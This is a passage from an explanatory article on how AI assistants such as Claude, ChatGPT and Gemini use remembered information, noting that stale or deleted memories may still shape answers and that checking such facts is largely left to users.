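The older version of Claude removed deleted chats from its summary. With the new version, someone who deletes an old conversation about a former employer may still get answers based on that conversation.

### Does anything check a remembered fact?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages explain how users can correct a memory, but neither describes a step in which the assistant checks a remembered fact before using it. Such a step may still exist, since developers can give a model instructions that don't appear on a help page. Anthropic's memory tool for developers instructs the model to look at its notes before starting work, but reading a note doesn't confirm that it is still true.

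Google also leaves much of the checking to the user. According to a Google product page, Gemini tries to identify the personal information it used so that the user can verify it. But Google warns in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that the label for saved information sometimes appears by mistake. OpenAI also warns that the sources listed below a ChatGPT answer may not include everything that influenced it.

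In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a user asks what they need to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. ChatGPT remembers their camera, its waterproof housing and two types of flash, then checks online which products are compatible. It relies on memory for the user's equipment, so if the user sold the camera last month, even careful research will lead to the wrong purchase.

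A web search couldn't reveal the sale, so ChatGPT would have to ask. Asking before every answer would be tiresome, but it would be worth a few seconds before an expensive purchase. The sample answer uses a quicker method. It lists the remembered equipment in its opening lines, so the user can notice an old camera before buying anything for it.
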